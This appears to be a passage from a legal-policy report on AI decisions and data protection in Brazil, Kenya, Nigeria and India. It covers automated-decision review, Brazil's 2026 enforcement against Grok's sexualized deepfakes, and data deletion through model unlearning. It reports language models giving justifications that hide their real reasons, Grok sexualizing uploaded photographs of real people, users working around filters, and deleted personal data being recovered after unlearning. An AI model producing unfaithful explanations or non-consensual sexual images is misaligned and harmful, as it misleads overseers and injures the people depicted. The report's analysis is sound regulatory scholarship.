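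Nigeria does not seem to have a published decision under section 37. In allAfrica's *Nigeria's AI Ambitions Vs. the Regulatory Void* (2026), Adetokunbo Abiola argues that weak enforcement makes the right unusable in practice. That is plausible, but the lack of cases could also mean that few Nigerians have tried to use a right that dates only from 2023. South Africa's section 71 is older and also appears to have no reported ruling interpreting it.

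### The ANPD's planned rules

Brazil's data protection agency (ANPD) could settle some of these questions by regulation, but it is moving slowly. It opened its AI project, which covers article 20, in May 2024 and asked the public for comments that November. ANPD (2025) consolidated the responses in a technical note. *Balanço da Agenda Regulatória 2025–2026* (Machado and Vieira, 2026) reports that staff were still drafting the rules at the end of June 2026. A separate regulation on people's rights, which also covers article 20, was further along. The agency had published its impact analysis, but the board had not yet decided whether to open the draft to public consultation. Neither project was finished in October, according to Queiroz.

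In its draft *Agenda Regulatória* for 2027 and 2028, ANPD now proposes a separate project on reviewing automated decisions. The agency would apparently publish an impact analysis in the first half of 2028 and consult the public in the second. The draft sets no date for final approval, so these rules are unlikely before 2029. The regulation on people's rights could come sooner, since the draft schedules its approval for early 2027, and it might at least set deadlines for answering requests. The draft agenda was open for comments from 1 September to 16 October 2026 (ANPD, 2026).

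ANPD (2026) justifies the project by citing opaque models, people's lack of technical knowledge and the court rulings on ride-hailing apps. The draft agenda also includes criteria for when companies might have to involve a human, which would partly restore what the 2019 veto removed. Companies could object that an agency may not use regulation to impose a duty that the president vetoed and Congress declined to revive. The agency could reasonably answer that the veto removed a rule for every review, and that a narrower requirement, say for welfare benefits or for removing a driver, would only define what an adequate review is. A court would probably have to decide whether the agency may impose such a requirement.

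### Three borderline examples

Suppose a bank officer signs every loan decision and always follows the model's recommendation. Under the Kenyan definition, these are probably automated decisions despite her signature. Her perfect agreement doesn't prove it, since she might study each file and find the model right. But if a careful officer would disagree with the model in 5% of cases, the chance that she would agree 200 times in a row is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500. Her workload is also evidence, because an officer who signs 300 files in an eight-hour day spends an average of 96 seconds on each.

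Brazil's law does not define "solely", which makes it more attractive there for a company to keep its model and have a person sign off on the decisions. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit bureau makes an automated decision when it calculates a score on which a lender draws strongly. Brazilian and Kenyan courts are free to adopt this reasoning and have good reason to, because otherwise companies could use a human signature to escape the law.

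Suppose a bank's fraud model blocks a customer's account for two days without human involvement. The only open questions are whether the effect is serious enough and whether an exception applies. For someone with a second account, the freeze may be only an inconvenience. Abiola describes Angela Olusola, a trader and mother of three, who could not buy food, pay fares or restock her business while a fraud model kept her account frozen for 48 to 72 hours. For her, the freeze would surely count as significant. Abiola gives no source for the story, but it shows why the seriousness of the effect has to depend on the customer.

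The bank could rely on its contract or its legal duties against fraud. Even if it loses that argument, the remedy may come too late, because Kenya's act allows a "reasonable" time for reconsideration and the freeze may end before anyone reads her request. The STJ's approach to drivers fits fairly well here. The bank may act first if it gives its reasons at once and lets the customer contest them afterwards, which should mean within hours when the account pays for food.

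A bank's chatbot might detect that a customer is in a hurry and repeatedly recommend the most expensive loan. If she chooses it herself, there is no refusal to reverse, and the bank has probably not made a decision under the Kenyan and Nigerian provisions. She has a better argument under Brazil's article 20 if the software has classified her as someone who doesn't compare prices, since that is a decision about her consumer profile. Data Privacy Brasil also counts the ranking of posts on social networks as an automated decision, and choosing which loan to recommend is similar.

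A chatbot that only flatters its users or talks them into a bad idea is much further from the article's scope. Even if the article did apply, a reviewer would probably have no single decision to review, because the effect builds up over a whole conversation.

### What an explanation can reveal

A person who wants to contest a decision needs to know the reasons for it. Under the Kenyan guidance, an insurer whose model rejects a claim as likely fraud has to explain the main factors and have a qualified person examine the claim afresh. People can also request the scores and inferences that a company holds about them, which is enough to expose a simple error, such as another person's debt in the file.

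It is harder to explain how a complex model combined correct data. Suppose a lender grants loans to applicants who score at least 612, and its model uses two facts, a late payment and frequent changes of SIM card:

| | No late payment | One late payment |
|---|---|---|
| Same SIM card | 620 | 610 |
| Frequent SIM changes | 615 | 560 |

An applicant with a late payment and several SIM cards scores 560. A common way to explain this is to calculate Shapley values, which divide the difference from a baseline among the factors. The method adds the factors in every possible order and averages the effect of each. For the late payment, this gives

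½ × [(610 − 620) + (560 − 615)] = −32.5

The same calculation gives −27.5 for the SIM cards, and the two numbers correctly add up to the 60 points she lost compared with an applicant who has neither mark against her. Without the late payment she would have scored 615 and received the loan, but without the SIM changes she would have scored 610 and still been refused. The two numbers don't show this difference, because they make the factors look about equally important.

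A person subject to an automated decision would learn more from a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have reversed the decision. But a model may use hundreds of facts, so many different changes could have reversed the decision, and the company can choose to mention the least embarrassing one.

Neither kind of explanation establishes whether SIM cards should count. Abiola suggests that people who often replace them tend to be low-income traders, and that lenders' models learn mainly from salaried smartphone users in Lagos. Testing that claim requires comparing many applicants' results, which an explanation given to one applicant does not allow. The LGPD partly fills this gap by letting the ANPD audit for discrimination when a company withholds information as a trade secret.

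Language models add a further difficulty because they can write a fluent justification for almost any decision. In experiments published in 2023, Turpin and colleagues rearranged the multiple-choice examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always "A". The models often switched to "A" on new questions, then defended the answer without mentioning the pattern. A lender that asks a newer model to explain a refusal may get a more accurate account, but it should not treat that account as a record of how the model reached its decision.

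### Whether reviews change the model

These rights correct decisions one at a time. Suppose a lender's model refuses 10,000 applicants a month, 500 of them by mistake. If one in a hundred refused applicants asks for a review, and those refused by mistake are no more likely to ask than the rest, reviewers will see about five of the mistakes. Even if they reverse all five, the other 495 applicants remain wrongly refused, and the model goes on making the same errors the next month.

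Defenders of the right can reply that reviews cost money and so give the company a reason to improve the model. This argument is strong where customers notice the decision at once. For example, a bank with a million transactions a day, 100 of them fraudulent, might use a model that catches 90 of the frauds but also wrongly freezes 0.1% of honest payments, or about 1,000 a day. If every affected customer demanded a review and each review took fifteen minutes, the bank would need about 31 full-time reviewers. Halving the false alarms would reduce that number by about 16.

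Refused loans create much less pressure, since few applicants ask for a review and the lender never learns whether those it turned away would have repaid. Reviews could supply some of that information, because when a refusal is reversed, the lender finds out whether the borrower repays. But someone has to record the results and use them to retrain the model, which none of the four provisions expressly requires. A company can also respond more cheaply by adding an employee who signs everything or by improving its appeal form. Under the Brazilian rulings on drivers, an app benefits from having a good appeal procedure, whether or not it changes its rules for flagging people.

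Kenya's Regulation 22 applies to the model itself. As the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner summarizes it, the regulation requires companies that make solely automated decisions to use appropriate statistical methods, minimize errors and process data in a way that eliminates discriminatory effects. If ten traders complained that a lender had refused them over their SIM cards, the regulator could use this rule to make the lender change its model instead of reviewing each refusal separately. The regulator does not seem to have used the rule this way yet.

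## Orders about what a model may generate: the Grok case in Brazil

In February 2026 Brazil's data protection regulator, the ANPD, tried to change how a model behaves by ordering X to stop Grok from generating sexualized images of children, or of adults who had not agreed to them. The order covered every such image that Grok might produce for anyone, whereas a driver who contests his removal from an app can get only that one decision reviewed.

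The scandal began around the New Year, when X users found that Grok would edit photographs of real people to sexualize them. Prompts such as "put her in a bikini" were enough, according to an AFP report carried by TRT World, *Brazil orders X to block Grok's sexualised deepfakes immediately*. Estimates of the scale varied widely. The ANPD's staff cited an estimate of one nude or sexual image a minute over a day. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated three million sexualized images within days, which would be about 150 a minute even if spread over two weeks.

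### Complaints and tests in January 2026

On 14 January the ANPD received a complaint from Erika Hilton, a federal deputy. She accused X of making these images easy to produce and spread, lacking effective safeguards, and ignoring a widely known risk. She also said X had left abusive images in Grok's training material and had failed to ban the users responsible. Idec, the consumer institute that had complained about Meta in 2024, filed its own complaint the same day. It wanted the ANPD to suspend the service in Brazil immediately, according to the law firm TozziniFreire. Instituto Alana and a secretariat in the president's communications office complained two days later.

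The ANPD's inspectors tested Grok from 9 to 16 January, starting before these complaints arrived. According to the ANPD staff's technical note of 20 January, the inspectors used the free versions on two websites, Grok's main site and one called Grok Imagine. They used photographs of a colleague from their unit and no images of children, real or synthetic.

| What staff asked for | What Grok did |
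|---|---|
| Explicit nude images of a specific person, with no photograph supplied | Generated them, but blurred them and blocked the download |
| The same images without the blur | Refused, saying it could not make sexual images based on public figures |
| Similar images of fictional people | Refused |
| Changes to photographs that staff uploaded | Replaced the person's clothes and put the person in an intimate, sexualized setting |

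Grok therefore had safeguards, but they failed in the more dangerous situation, when a user supplies a photograph. A photograph lets the user target a classmate or a neighbor, whereas without one an image model can usually depict only people who appear often in its training data. The colleague presumably agreed to the test, but Grok had no way to verify this and produced the images anyway.

The tests justified an investigation but would be weak evidence for a fine. The note does not give the number of attempts or specify which site altered the uploaded photographs. The site could matter because a later filing by X's Brazilian subsidiary lists Grok's main site, X and the mobile apps among the places that offer Grok, but not the second site. The inspectors also cited a report by journalists who, on 16 January, could still make such images with Grok Imagine and post them on X, after the company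 had announced new restrictions.

### The legal argument

The ANPD's staff treated a synthetic picture of an identifiable person as personal data, so generating one had to comply with the LGPD. Their first argument was that X had no legal ground, because sensitive data requires one of the grounds in article 11 and none fits a sexual image the person never agreed to. This argument works only if the images are sensitive data, a classification the note links to biometrics. Staff could also have relied on the LGPD's category of data about a person's sex life, although a fake image reveals nothing true about it.

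Their argument about purpose avoids this difficulty. People do not post holiday photographs for use in sexual images, so this use is incompatible with their reason for sharing them, even when the photographs are public. The argument also covers people who have never used X, since someone else can upload a picture of them.

The argument from good faith relied on X's own rules. In 2019 the company had banned explicit images made without the consent of the people in them, such as those that put someone's face on another person's naked body. In 2020 it banned sexual depictions of minors, including computer-generated ones. Staff argued that these rules led people to expect that X would not use their photographs in this way. By offering a tool that did so, X contradicted itself, which Brazilian law treats as a breach of good faith. If this were the only argument, a company could reduce its liability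 by promising its users less, but the other arguments do not depend on what a company has promised.

The staff also cited article 14 of the LGPD, which requires any processing of children's data to serve their best interests, something no sexualized image of a child could do.

The LGPD's principle of prevention is the part of the argument most relevant to other AI systems. The staff interpreted it as a duty to build safeguards into a system from the design stage, watch for abuse, and reassess the risks when new features could make the system more harmful. X had earlier rated the general risks as minimal, so the staff took the flood of images as a sign that its method of assessing risks was weak. They also noted that app stores listed Grok as suitable from the age of 12, which gave people more reason to expect strict safeguards.

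Article 46, which the staff cited alongside article 49 and prevention, requires protection against "any form" of improper or unlawful processing. That wording is broad enough to include what a company's own product does at a user's request, although X could object that both articles are about information security, such as keeping hackers out of a database.

X's most natural defense is that the user chose the photograph and wrote the prompt. The staff accepted that the initiative may come from the user, but reasoned that X was not a neutral intermediary, because the harm becomes possible only through the model's processing and X had deliberately built this function into its network.

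A comparison with ordinary photo-editing software supports this. Someone who fakes a nude image on her own computer processes the data herself, and the software company never receives the photograph. Grok runs on a company's servers, and the company decides which requests to refuse. The LGPD also exempts individuals who process data for purely private purposes. If the company were excused too because the user wrote the prompt, the law might hold nobody responsible for an image that a user made at home and kept.

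Users remain responsible even when the company is also held responsible. In July 2026 xAI sued a Grok user over sexual deepfakes of minors (Souza, *xAI de Musk processa usuário do Grok por criar ‘deepfakes’ sexuais*, 2026). Such a lawsuit may deter some people, but it comes after the images have been made.

### The joint recommendation of 20 January

The ANPD did not act alone. On the day its staff signed the note, it joined the federal prosecution service (MPF) and the national consumer secretariat (Senacon) in a recommendation to X's Brazilian subsidiary. A recommendation is not binding, but a company that ignores one can expect an order or a lawsuit. MPF, Senacon and ANPD told X to:

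- immediately stop Grok from generating sexualized images, video or audio of children, or of identifiable adults without their authorization, in every version and payment plan;
- set up procedures within 30 days to find, review and delete such material already on X;
- enforce its own rules by permanently suspending the accounts responsible, and prove it in monthly reports from the end of February;
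- give people an effective way to report fake sexual content that depicts them;
- write an impact report on generating content from the photographs, video and audio that users upload.

X had until 27 January to confirm the first measure, accept the others and propose a timetable for them.

The authorities required X's impact report to identify the company's legal ground, the source of the data and any transfers abroad. X also had to state the risk before its safeguards, the risk remaining after them, and the level of risk it considered acceptable. Few companies volunteer that last figure, and it would give the ANPD something concrete to dispute. But the required contents did not expressly include test results, so X could have completed the report without revealing how often Grok still produced these images.

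The first demand covered content made by manipulating real photographs, video or voice recordings. It might not cover an explicit image of a famous actress that Grok made from her name alone, like the blurred images in the first test.

The recommendation combined several bodies of law:

| Body of law | How the authorities used it |
|---|---|
| Data protection (LGPD) | To challenge the use of people's images and demand the impact report |
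| Consumer protection | To treat Grok as an unsafe service, and X's failure to enforce its own terms as possible misleading advertising |
| Child protection | To require X to prevent threats to children's rights, under the Constitution and the child statute of 1990 |
| Criminal law | To identify offences that Grok made easier, including faking a child's participation in a sexual scene and psychological violence against women |
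| Internet law (Marco Civil da Internet) | To argue that X was a co-author of the images and so had no immunity for them |

The closest parallel to the ANPD's argument about prompts is in Brazil's internet law, the Marco Civil. Article 19 of the 2014 law generally protected platforms from liability for users' posts unless they disobeyed a court order. The authorities doubted that it applied here, because a user and X's own tool had made the images together. Even if it applied, its protection was limited, because the Supreme Court had recently declared the article partly unconstitutional and held that platforms have a duty of care to prevent the mass circulation of content that constitutes especially serious crimes.

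Most of these demands could have had a legal basis without data protection law. Child protection and criminal law strongly support a ban on sexualized images of children, and consumer law and the right to one's image support a ban on sexualized images of adults. Only the demand for an impact report clearly needs the LGPD. In *Grok, sexualização e nudez infantil*, Feitoza and Lins likewise find possible breaches of the Constitution and the child statute as well as the LGPD, and they think that civil liability and a collective lawsuit are viable. In practice, the LGPD mainly contributed an agency that already had inspectors, an open file on Grok and the power to give orders.

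### The orders of 11 February and their aftermath

X replied that it had deleted thousands of posts and suspended hundreds of accounts. On 11 February the three authorities found this insufficient, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority, Federal Public Prosecutor's Office, and National Consumer Secretariat* (2026). X had provided no evidence or technical documentation to show that its measures worked, and preliminary tests indicated that Grok was still generating sexualized content of children and of adults who had not consented.

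The ANPD and Senacon therefore ordered X to block such content immediately in all versions of Grok and gave it five business days to document that the corrections were effective. The MPF required monthly reports with figures on deleted content and suspended accounts. The authorities warned that X could face fines, sanction proceedings or lawsuits if it did not comply.

It is difficult to tell how much these orders changed Grok. X had announced on 15 January, before the Brazilian recommendation, that it would stop Grok from undressing real people in countries where this was illegal. AFP reported that it was unclear which countries that meant. X was also under pressure from Britain, France and several Asian governments at the time. The February tests suggest that the restrictions had not fully worked in Brazil by then.

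In April the ANPD expected to reach a preliminary decision by the end of June (Figueiredo, *Brazil’s probe into Grok AI deepfakes to reach preliminary decision by June*, 2026). X's evidence consisted largely of its own statements. On 20 August the agency's files still listed Grok as under inspection. Five days later the ANPD announced a R$153.7 million fine against TikTok for failing to protect children's data (ANPD, 2026), so it is willing to impose large penalties on a social network.

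X has changed how it describes the risk. In X Brasil's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026), which Brazil's electoral court required for the October elections, the company rated the risk from deepfakes and other manipulated media as high before safeguards and low after them. It listed filters on Grok's training data, inputs and outputs, rules for refusing requests, and adversarial testing. The plan concerned elections, not sexual images, and the low rating after safeguards is the company's own assessment, but the high initial rating is more credible than a claim that the general risks are minimal.

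### The ANPD's monitoring of other AI applications

In August 2026 the ANPD began asking other AI companies about the kind of image at issue in the Grok case, this time with a more specific legal basis. Two presidential decrees of 20 May had made the agency responsible for enforcing new duties on internet companies. Decree 12.976, on protecting women online, prohibits using AI to generate or alter intimate content of another person.

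ANPD (2026) selected ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, Copilot, Claude, DeepSeek and Perplexity, along with Apple's and Google's app stores. It left out Grok because of the existing inspection. Each AI company had ten business days to say whether its product could create or alter intimate content of other people. Companies that answered no had to describe the filters that prevented it, and those that answered yes had to explain how they would stop it, by when if possible, and how they would check that the fix worked.

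The app stores had to explain how they review and remove apps made for this purpose. They also had to provide download figures for April to July 2026 and contact details for the developers of suspicious apps. The ANPD had compiled a list of these apps with help from the justice ministry and Derechos Digitales, a digital rights group. In a second phase, it planned to question enough developers to cover at least 95% of downloads, and to finish by November.

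This could reach far more products than a case against one chatbot, including small "nudify" apps whose developers may have no office in Brazil. But the letters called for yes-or-no answers where possible, with short explanations, and included no question about how often the filters failed. X had also described its safeguards to the ANPD, and the agency found their weaknesses by testing Grok. The staff's plan includes checking whether filters are sufficient and effective, which would be hard to do from the answers alone.

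The decrees also make the data protection argument less necessary, because the ANPD no longer has to show that a fake nude is sensitive data before objecting to one. But a company could argue that a decree may only implement existing statutes and that this prohibition goes beyond the Marco Civil. If a court agreed, the ANPD could still rely on the LGPD, which is a statute.

The agency's role has also expanded. A parallel exercise covers internet platforms' duties toward women and children (ANPD). In August, *Novo ‘xerife’ das redes no Brasil, agência mira WhatsApp, Instagram, ChatGPT* (Panho, 2026) reported that the ANPD would check other platforms and AI tools after suspending live streams on Discord. By 27 November, it was working with the justice ministry and the federal police to examine platforms' safeguards against AI-made images of child sexual abuse, according to *Brasil cobra plataformas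 para barrar criação de imagens de violência sexual infantil* (Jornal de Brasília, 2026).

### Indonesia, Malaysia and India

Three Asian governments acted against Grok before Brazil did, and none of them relied mainly on data protection law:

| | What the government did in 2026 | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Blocked Grok on 10 January and restored access on 1 February | Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020, which forbids online services to facilitate prohibited content |
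| Malaysia | Restricted access on 11 January and restored it on 23 January | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, section 233, on obscene and offensive content |
| India | On 2 January, gave X 72 hours to report what it had done | Information Technology Act 2000 and the intermediary rules of 2021 |

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok entirely. This took it away from people who used it for homework or translation, but it stopped the local service from producing the images while the governments negotiated with the company. Malaysia restored access after X added safeguards. The ANPD's more precise approach left the rest of Grok available, but Grok could keep making the images while X and the authorities exchanged documents.

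India threatened to remove X's legal immunity for what its users post. X responded by blocking about 3,500 items and deleting more than 600 accounts, according to Indian officials. India could hardly have used its Digital Personal Data Protection Act, because the relevant duties do not begin until May 2027.

Content laws also cover some images that data protection law does not. An obscene picture of an invented person could break Malaysia's law, but it is not personal data. But a law against obscenity may not cover a fake image that is humiliating without being obscene, such as one that shows a Muslim woman without her headscarf. A data protection authority could object to that image because it uses her photograph for a purpose she never agreed to.

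In Europe, Italy's privacy regulator warned that making such content from real people's images or voices could breach the GDPR, while Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation under online safety law.

### Whether the reasoning extends to other outputs

The ANPD's reasoning would apply most easily to cloned voices. If an app copies a woman's voice from a video and a fraudster uses it to ask her mother for money, that use is plainly incompatible with the purpose of the original recording. The harm is serious and foreseeable, and the company behind the app could reduce it by requiring proof that the speaker agreed to the cloning.

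False statements about real people are a harder case. If a chatbot invents a fraud conviction for an accountant, the argument about sensitive data fails, because the LGPD does not list criminal records as sensitive. There may also be no photograph or post that the company has used for the wrong purpose. The principles of prevention and accuracy still apply. A regulator could reasonably expect the chatbot to check a source before accusing a named person of a crime, but not to be right every time.

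The purpose argument is too broad on its own. It would also prohibit turning a president's official portrait into a cartoon, because the portrait was not published for that use, and such a ban would be absurd. The Grok images differ because the harm is severe and there is no comparable public interest in them. The duty of prevention can take account of both differences, so it is a better basis for future orders than purpose alone.

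The prevention principle covers only harm from processing personal data. A regulator might therefore use it against a companion app that exploits what a lonely user has revealed about herself, but not against a chatbot that gives everyone the same dangerous medical advice.

### The free-expression objection

The authorities banned "sexualized or eroticized" depictions without defining either word. The ban clearly covers an explicit nude, but a company that fears a fine might also block a swimwear advertisement, a breastfeeding campaign or a caricature of a senator in his underwear. Automated filters tend to block too much when companies are penalized only for blocking too little, and users may never learn which rule led to the block.

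The order's scope answers much of this objection. For adults, it concerned identifiable people who had not given permission, so it did not restrict erotic images of fictional characters. It also left people free to criticize a politician in words or draw the caricature by hand. The LGPD exempts processing solely for artistic or journalistic purposes, although it is hard to determine whether someone using a general-purpose chatbot is an artist. The objection has no force for sexual images of children.

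There is still a good case for a clearer definition, which the ANPD could provide by publishing examples of what falls inside and outside it. X's own election plan suggests that the conflict is manageable. The company rated the risk that its content policies would restrict legitimate political speech as negligible once its safeguards were in place, though it was assessing the social network's rules, not filters on Grok's images.

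### Feasibility

Grok cannot tell from a photograph whether the person in it has agreed to a sexualized edit. X could ask users to confirm that the person consented, but someone who wants to humiliate an ex-girlfriend will click "yes". The practical solution is to refuse all sexualized edits of photographs of real people. Some consenting adults would lose a feature they wanted, but that seems a small loss compared with the harm to people who never consented.

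No filter is perfect, however, and people will keep looking for prompts that get around it. Suppose a filter fails once in every 100 attempts. An inspector who tries 20 independent prompts has about an 18% chance of seeing a failure (1 − 0.99²⁰), while one who tries 200 has about an 87% chance. If a single image proves a violation, the result depends largely on how many prompts the inspector tries. A fairer test would use a fixed set of prompts, set a maximum failure rate, and require the company to fix new workarounds within a certain time. The LGPD is compatible with such a test because article 6 requires measures to prevent harm, not a guarantee that harm will never occur.

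This objection is less convincing when applied to Grok in January 2026. In the ANPD's tests, Grok refused to remove a blur and refused to make explicit images of fictional people, but it changed a real person's clothes in an uploaded photograph and put the person in a sexualized setting. A company that could block the first two requests could surely have done more to block the third.

X's Brazilian subsidiary stated in its election plan that it has no technical or legal means to intervene in how Grok works, because only the foreign companies that run X and develop the model can do that. The authorities had anticipated this kind of argument in January by citing article 11 of the Marco Civil, which applies Brazilian privacy law to foreign companies that serve the Brazilian public or have a group company in Brazil. Brazil can also pressure the foreign companies directly. In August 2024 the Supreme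 Court blocked X nationwide for defying its orders, and it restored access in October only after the company had complied and paid its fines.

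## Correcting or deleting personal data in a trained model

An order about outputs, like the one against Grok, does not require a company to change the model's weights. Suppose a chatbot keeps generating the claim that the accountant in Lagos has been convicted of fraud. She may want the company to remove whatever in the model produces the claim, so that it cannot reappear in another product or when someone words the question differently. Data protection laws give people rights to correction and deletion, but legislators designed those rights for files.

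### The rights in four laws

| | Correction | Deletion | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, art. 18 | Incomplete, inaccurate or outdated data | Unnecessary, excessive or unlawfully processed data; data processed with consent, with exceptions | To processing without consent, if it breaks the law |
| Nigeria, ss. 34 and 36 | Inaccurate, outdated, incomplete or misleading data | Data the company no longer needs and has no other legal ground to keep; inaccurate data it cannot feasibly correct | To processing, unless the company shows overriding grounds |
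| Kenya, ss. 36 and 40 | Inaccurate, outdated, incomplete or misleading data | Irrelevant, excessive or unlawfully obtained data; data the company may no longer keep | To processing, unless the company has a compelling interest or needs the data for a legal claim |
| India, s. 12, from May 2027 | Inaccurate, misleading, incomplete or outdated data processed with consent | Data processed with consent, unless the purpose or another law requires keeping it | None, but people can withdraw consent |

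Nigeria's wording suits AI best. If a company tells someone that it cannot correct its model's output about them, the act requires it to delete the data instead. India's wording is the least suitable, because section 12 covers only data that a company processes with the person's consent. A landlord whose name a developer scraped from a tenant's post never consented, so section 12 gives him no right to deletion, though he could complain that the developer had no legal ground for using his data.

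A training set is much harder to search for one person's data than a customer database, where a company can find the person's row and change it. A Dutch complaint against OpenAI illustrates this. The complainant had asked for a copy of all their personal data that OpenAI had used for training. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), OpenAI answered that its training data has no index by person. It could search for an identifier such as an email address, and found no match for the complainant's, but such a search would miss other mentions of the person.

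OpenAI promised to filter the complainant's verified data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account. The complainant had earlier said they were dissatisfied but sent the regulator nothing further, so the regulator treated the case as settled. The settlement did not require changes to existing models.

Even if a regulator follows the EDPB and accepts that weights can contain personal data, a model's weights may contain none about the accountant. The model might generate the false conviction simply because accountants and fraud often appear together in news reports. In that case there is no record to delete, and only a change in the model's behavior would help her.

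### Output filters

An output filter is the weakest remedy and the quickest to apply. It blocks answers that contain the disputed information but leaves the model unchanged. Speed matters in Kenya, where the 2021 regulations give companies fourteen days to respond to a request for erasure.

In *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, OpenAI offers to stop information from appearing in ChatGPT's responses, but not to remove it from the weights. Applicants must supply proof of identity, links to the chats and detailed reasons. OpenAI then weighs the person's privacy against free expression and the public interest. It cannot investigate disputed facts itself and relies on the evidence in the request, so the accountant would have to find a way to document that she has no conviction. She could apply from Lagos, because OpenAI's policy for the rest of the world, in a copy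 kept by ConductAtlas, also lets people ask for correction or removal of false output.

OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) adds that the company considers such requests in light of the law and "the technical capabilities of our models". But European regulators' task force on ChatGPT had already written in 2024 that a company cannot use technical impossibility to justify breaking the law, as The Decoder reported.

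Filters can also block too much. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue in 2023 because ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery. Another was David Mayer, which OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged by mistake. Blocking a name suppresses true statements as well as false ones, and it affects everyone who shares the name. A filter that blocked the accountant's name only when it appeared with a claim of fraud would be narrower, but it might miss the same accusation in Yoruba or Nigerian Pidgin.

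Nor does the developer's filter protect the accountant from copies of an open-weight model that other companies run themselves.

### Editing and approximate unlearning

Editing changes only a few of the model's weights. Parts of a language model work roughly like a lookup table, in which an internal pattern for "the Eiffel Tower" triggers a signal that makes "Paris" the likely next word. An editing method finds a layer that contributes strongly to this link and adjusts its weights so that the same pattern triggers a different signal. Editing suits correction better than deletion because it replaces a wrong answer with a right one.

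However, the change may not carry over to related questions. A model edited to give a woman's correct year of birth might still get her age wrong. Editing also does not reliably erase the old fact. In experiments on an edited GPT-J, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) recovered supposedly deleted facts 38% of the time.

Approximate unlearning gives the finished model extra training. The usual methods make the model worse at producing the targeted information, often while training it on other examples so that it does not forget those. One variant trains the model to answer "I don't know" instead. All of these methods take far less computation than retraining the model from scratch.

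Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested whether personal information could still be recovered from a model after unlearning. They invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, blood type, postcode and social insurance number, and trained two models, DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B, until both could reproduce every detail. They then applied five unlearning methods to some of the details and tried to recover them from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers.

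With one method, the model gave nonsensical answers to every question about the targeted postcodes, so it seemed to have forgotten them completely. The researchers recovered nearly 97% of them. The "I don't know" method also failed, as these results for DeepSeek-7B show. A score of 0 means that every answer was exactly right, and higher scores mean larger errors:

| | Year of birth | Blood type | Social insurance number | Postcode |
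|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Recovery test | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.13 |

The researchers ran the same kind of test on a model trained without the targeted details, and its scores stayed around chance, so lucky guesses do not explain the recoveries. One method, negative preference optimization, resisted recovery better, but a wider search for postcodes and insurance numbers still came closer to the correct values than random guessing. Settings that withstood the recovery test often made the model worse at other tasks.

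The 97% figure needs some caution because the postcode test covered only five people and the score counts matching characters, not whole postcodes. The researchers had also made the models memorize the profiles perfectly, whereas a private person's details usually appear only a few times in a real model's training data. They could also read the model's internal probabilities, which chatbot users normally cannot do, though anyone who downloads an open-weight model can.

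In some cases, ordinary access to a model may still be enough to extract personal data after unlearning. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) warns that a model can pass the standard tests of forgetting and still reveal the information when someone words the request differently. A regulator that follows the EDPB's approach should therefore not accept approximate unlearning as deletion merely because the chatbot no longer answers the obvious question. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, lists guarantees of forgetting among the field's unsolved problems.

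Even successful unlearning might not last in a product. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that tests of a model alone cannot establish that information is gone from the external stores connected to it, or that later updates won't bring it back. If a developer removes the accountant's address from a chatbot's model but the chatbot can still find it in a saved conversation, she has gained little. But the developer can delete the saved conversation completely, because it is an ordinary record. A developer that kept facts about private people in a searchable store, and out of the training set, would find deletion requests much easier to handle.

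### Retraining and exact unlearning

The surest way to remove someone's data without giving up the model is to train it again from the beginning without that data. Researchers call a method exact unlearning if it gives the same distribution of results as this retraining would. Let *M* be the training method, *D* the full dataset, *D′* the dataset without the person's records, and *U* the unlearning procedure. For every set *S* of possible models, the definition requires

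P(*U*(*M*(*D*)) ∈ *S*) = P(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*)

The definition compares probabilities because training is partly random. Two training runs on identical data usually start from different random weights and end with different ones, so the definition cannot require unlearning to reproduce one particular model. Exact unlearning removes only what the model learned from the person's own records. If the model generated the false claim of a fraud conviction from general patterns, a retrained model could generate it again.

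*Unlearning Imperative* (2025) estimates that retraining a large model could cost millions of dollars and take weeks of work. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper exact method in 2021. The developer divides the dataset into separate parts, called shards, trains one model on each, and combines the models' answers, for example by a vote. Each record affects only one model, so deleting a record requires retraining only that model.

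With 20 equal shards, removing one record means retraining one of the 20 models, or about one twentieth of the system. If the whole system cost $10 million to train, the removal would cost about $500,000. The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. Removing ten records spread randomly across the shards would affect about eight shards, since 20 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰) ≈ 8, so the developer would have to retrain about 40% of the system. Removing a hundred records would mean retraining nearly all of it.

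Developers rarely train large language models this way, mainly because each model would learn from only a twentieth of the text, and language models improve considerably with more data. If each of the 20 models were as large as the original, running all of them for every answer would also take about twenty times as much computing power. Smaller models would need less, but their answers would probably be worse.

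The method also works best when all of a person's data is in one shard. A woman mentioned on thirty web pages would probably have data in about sixteen of the twenty shards. The developer could avoid this by grouping pages by person before training, but that would require the index of people that OpenAI says it does not have. Building one would create a large, sensitive collection of personal data.

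### Complaints about false statements

Most of the well-known complaints about chatbots' false statements come from Europe, and regulators have been slow to decide them.

In 2023 the privacy researcher Lukasz Olejnik complained to Poland's regulator, UODO, that ChatGPT had produced inaccurate information about him and that OpenAI had not corrected it. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI first blocked requests that mentioned him, although he had not asked it to, and later told him it could not correct the errors. In May 2025, *OpenAI's ChatGPT to face data protection decision in Poland in coming weeks* (Newman, 2025) reported that a decision was near, but UODO does not appear to have published one.

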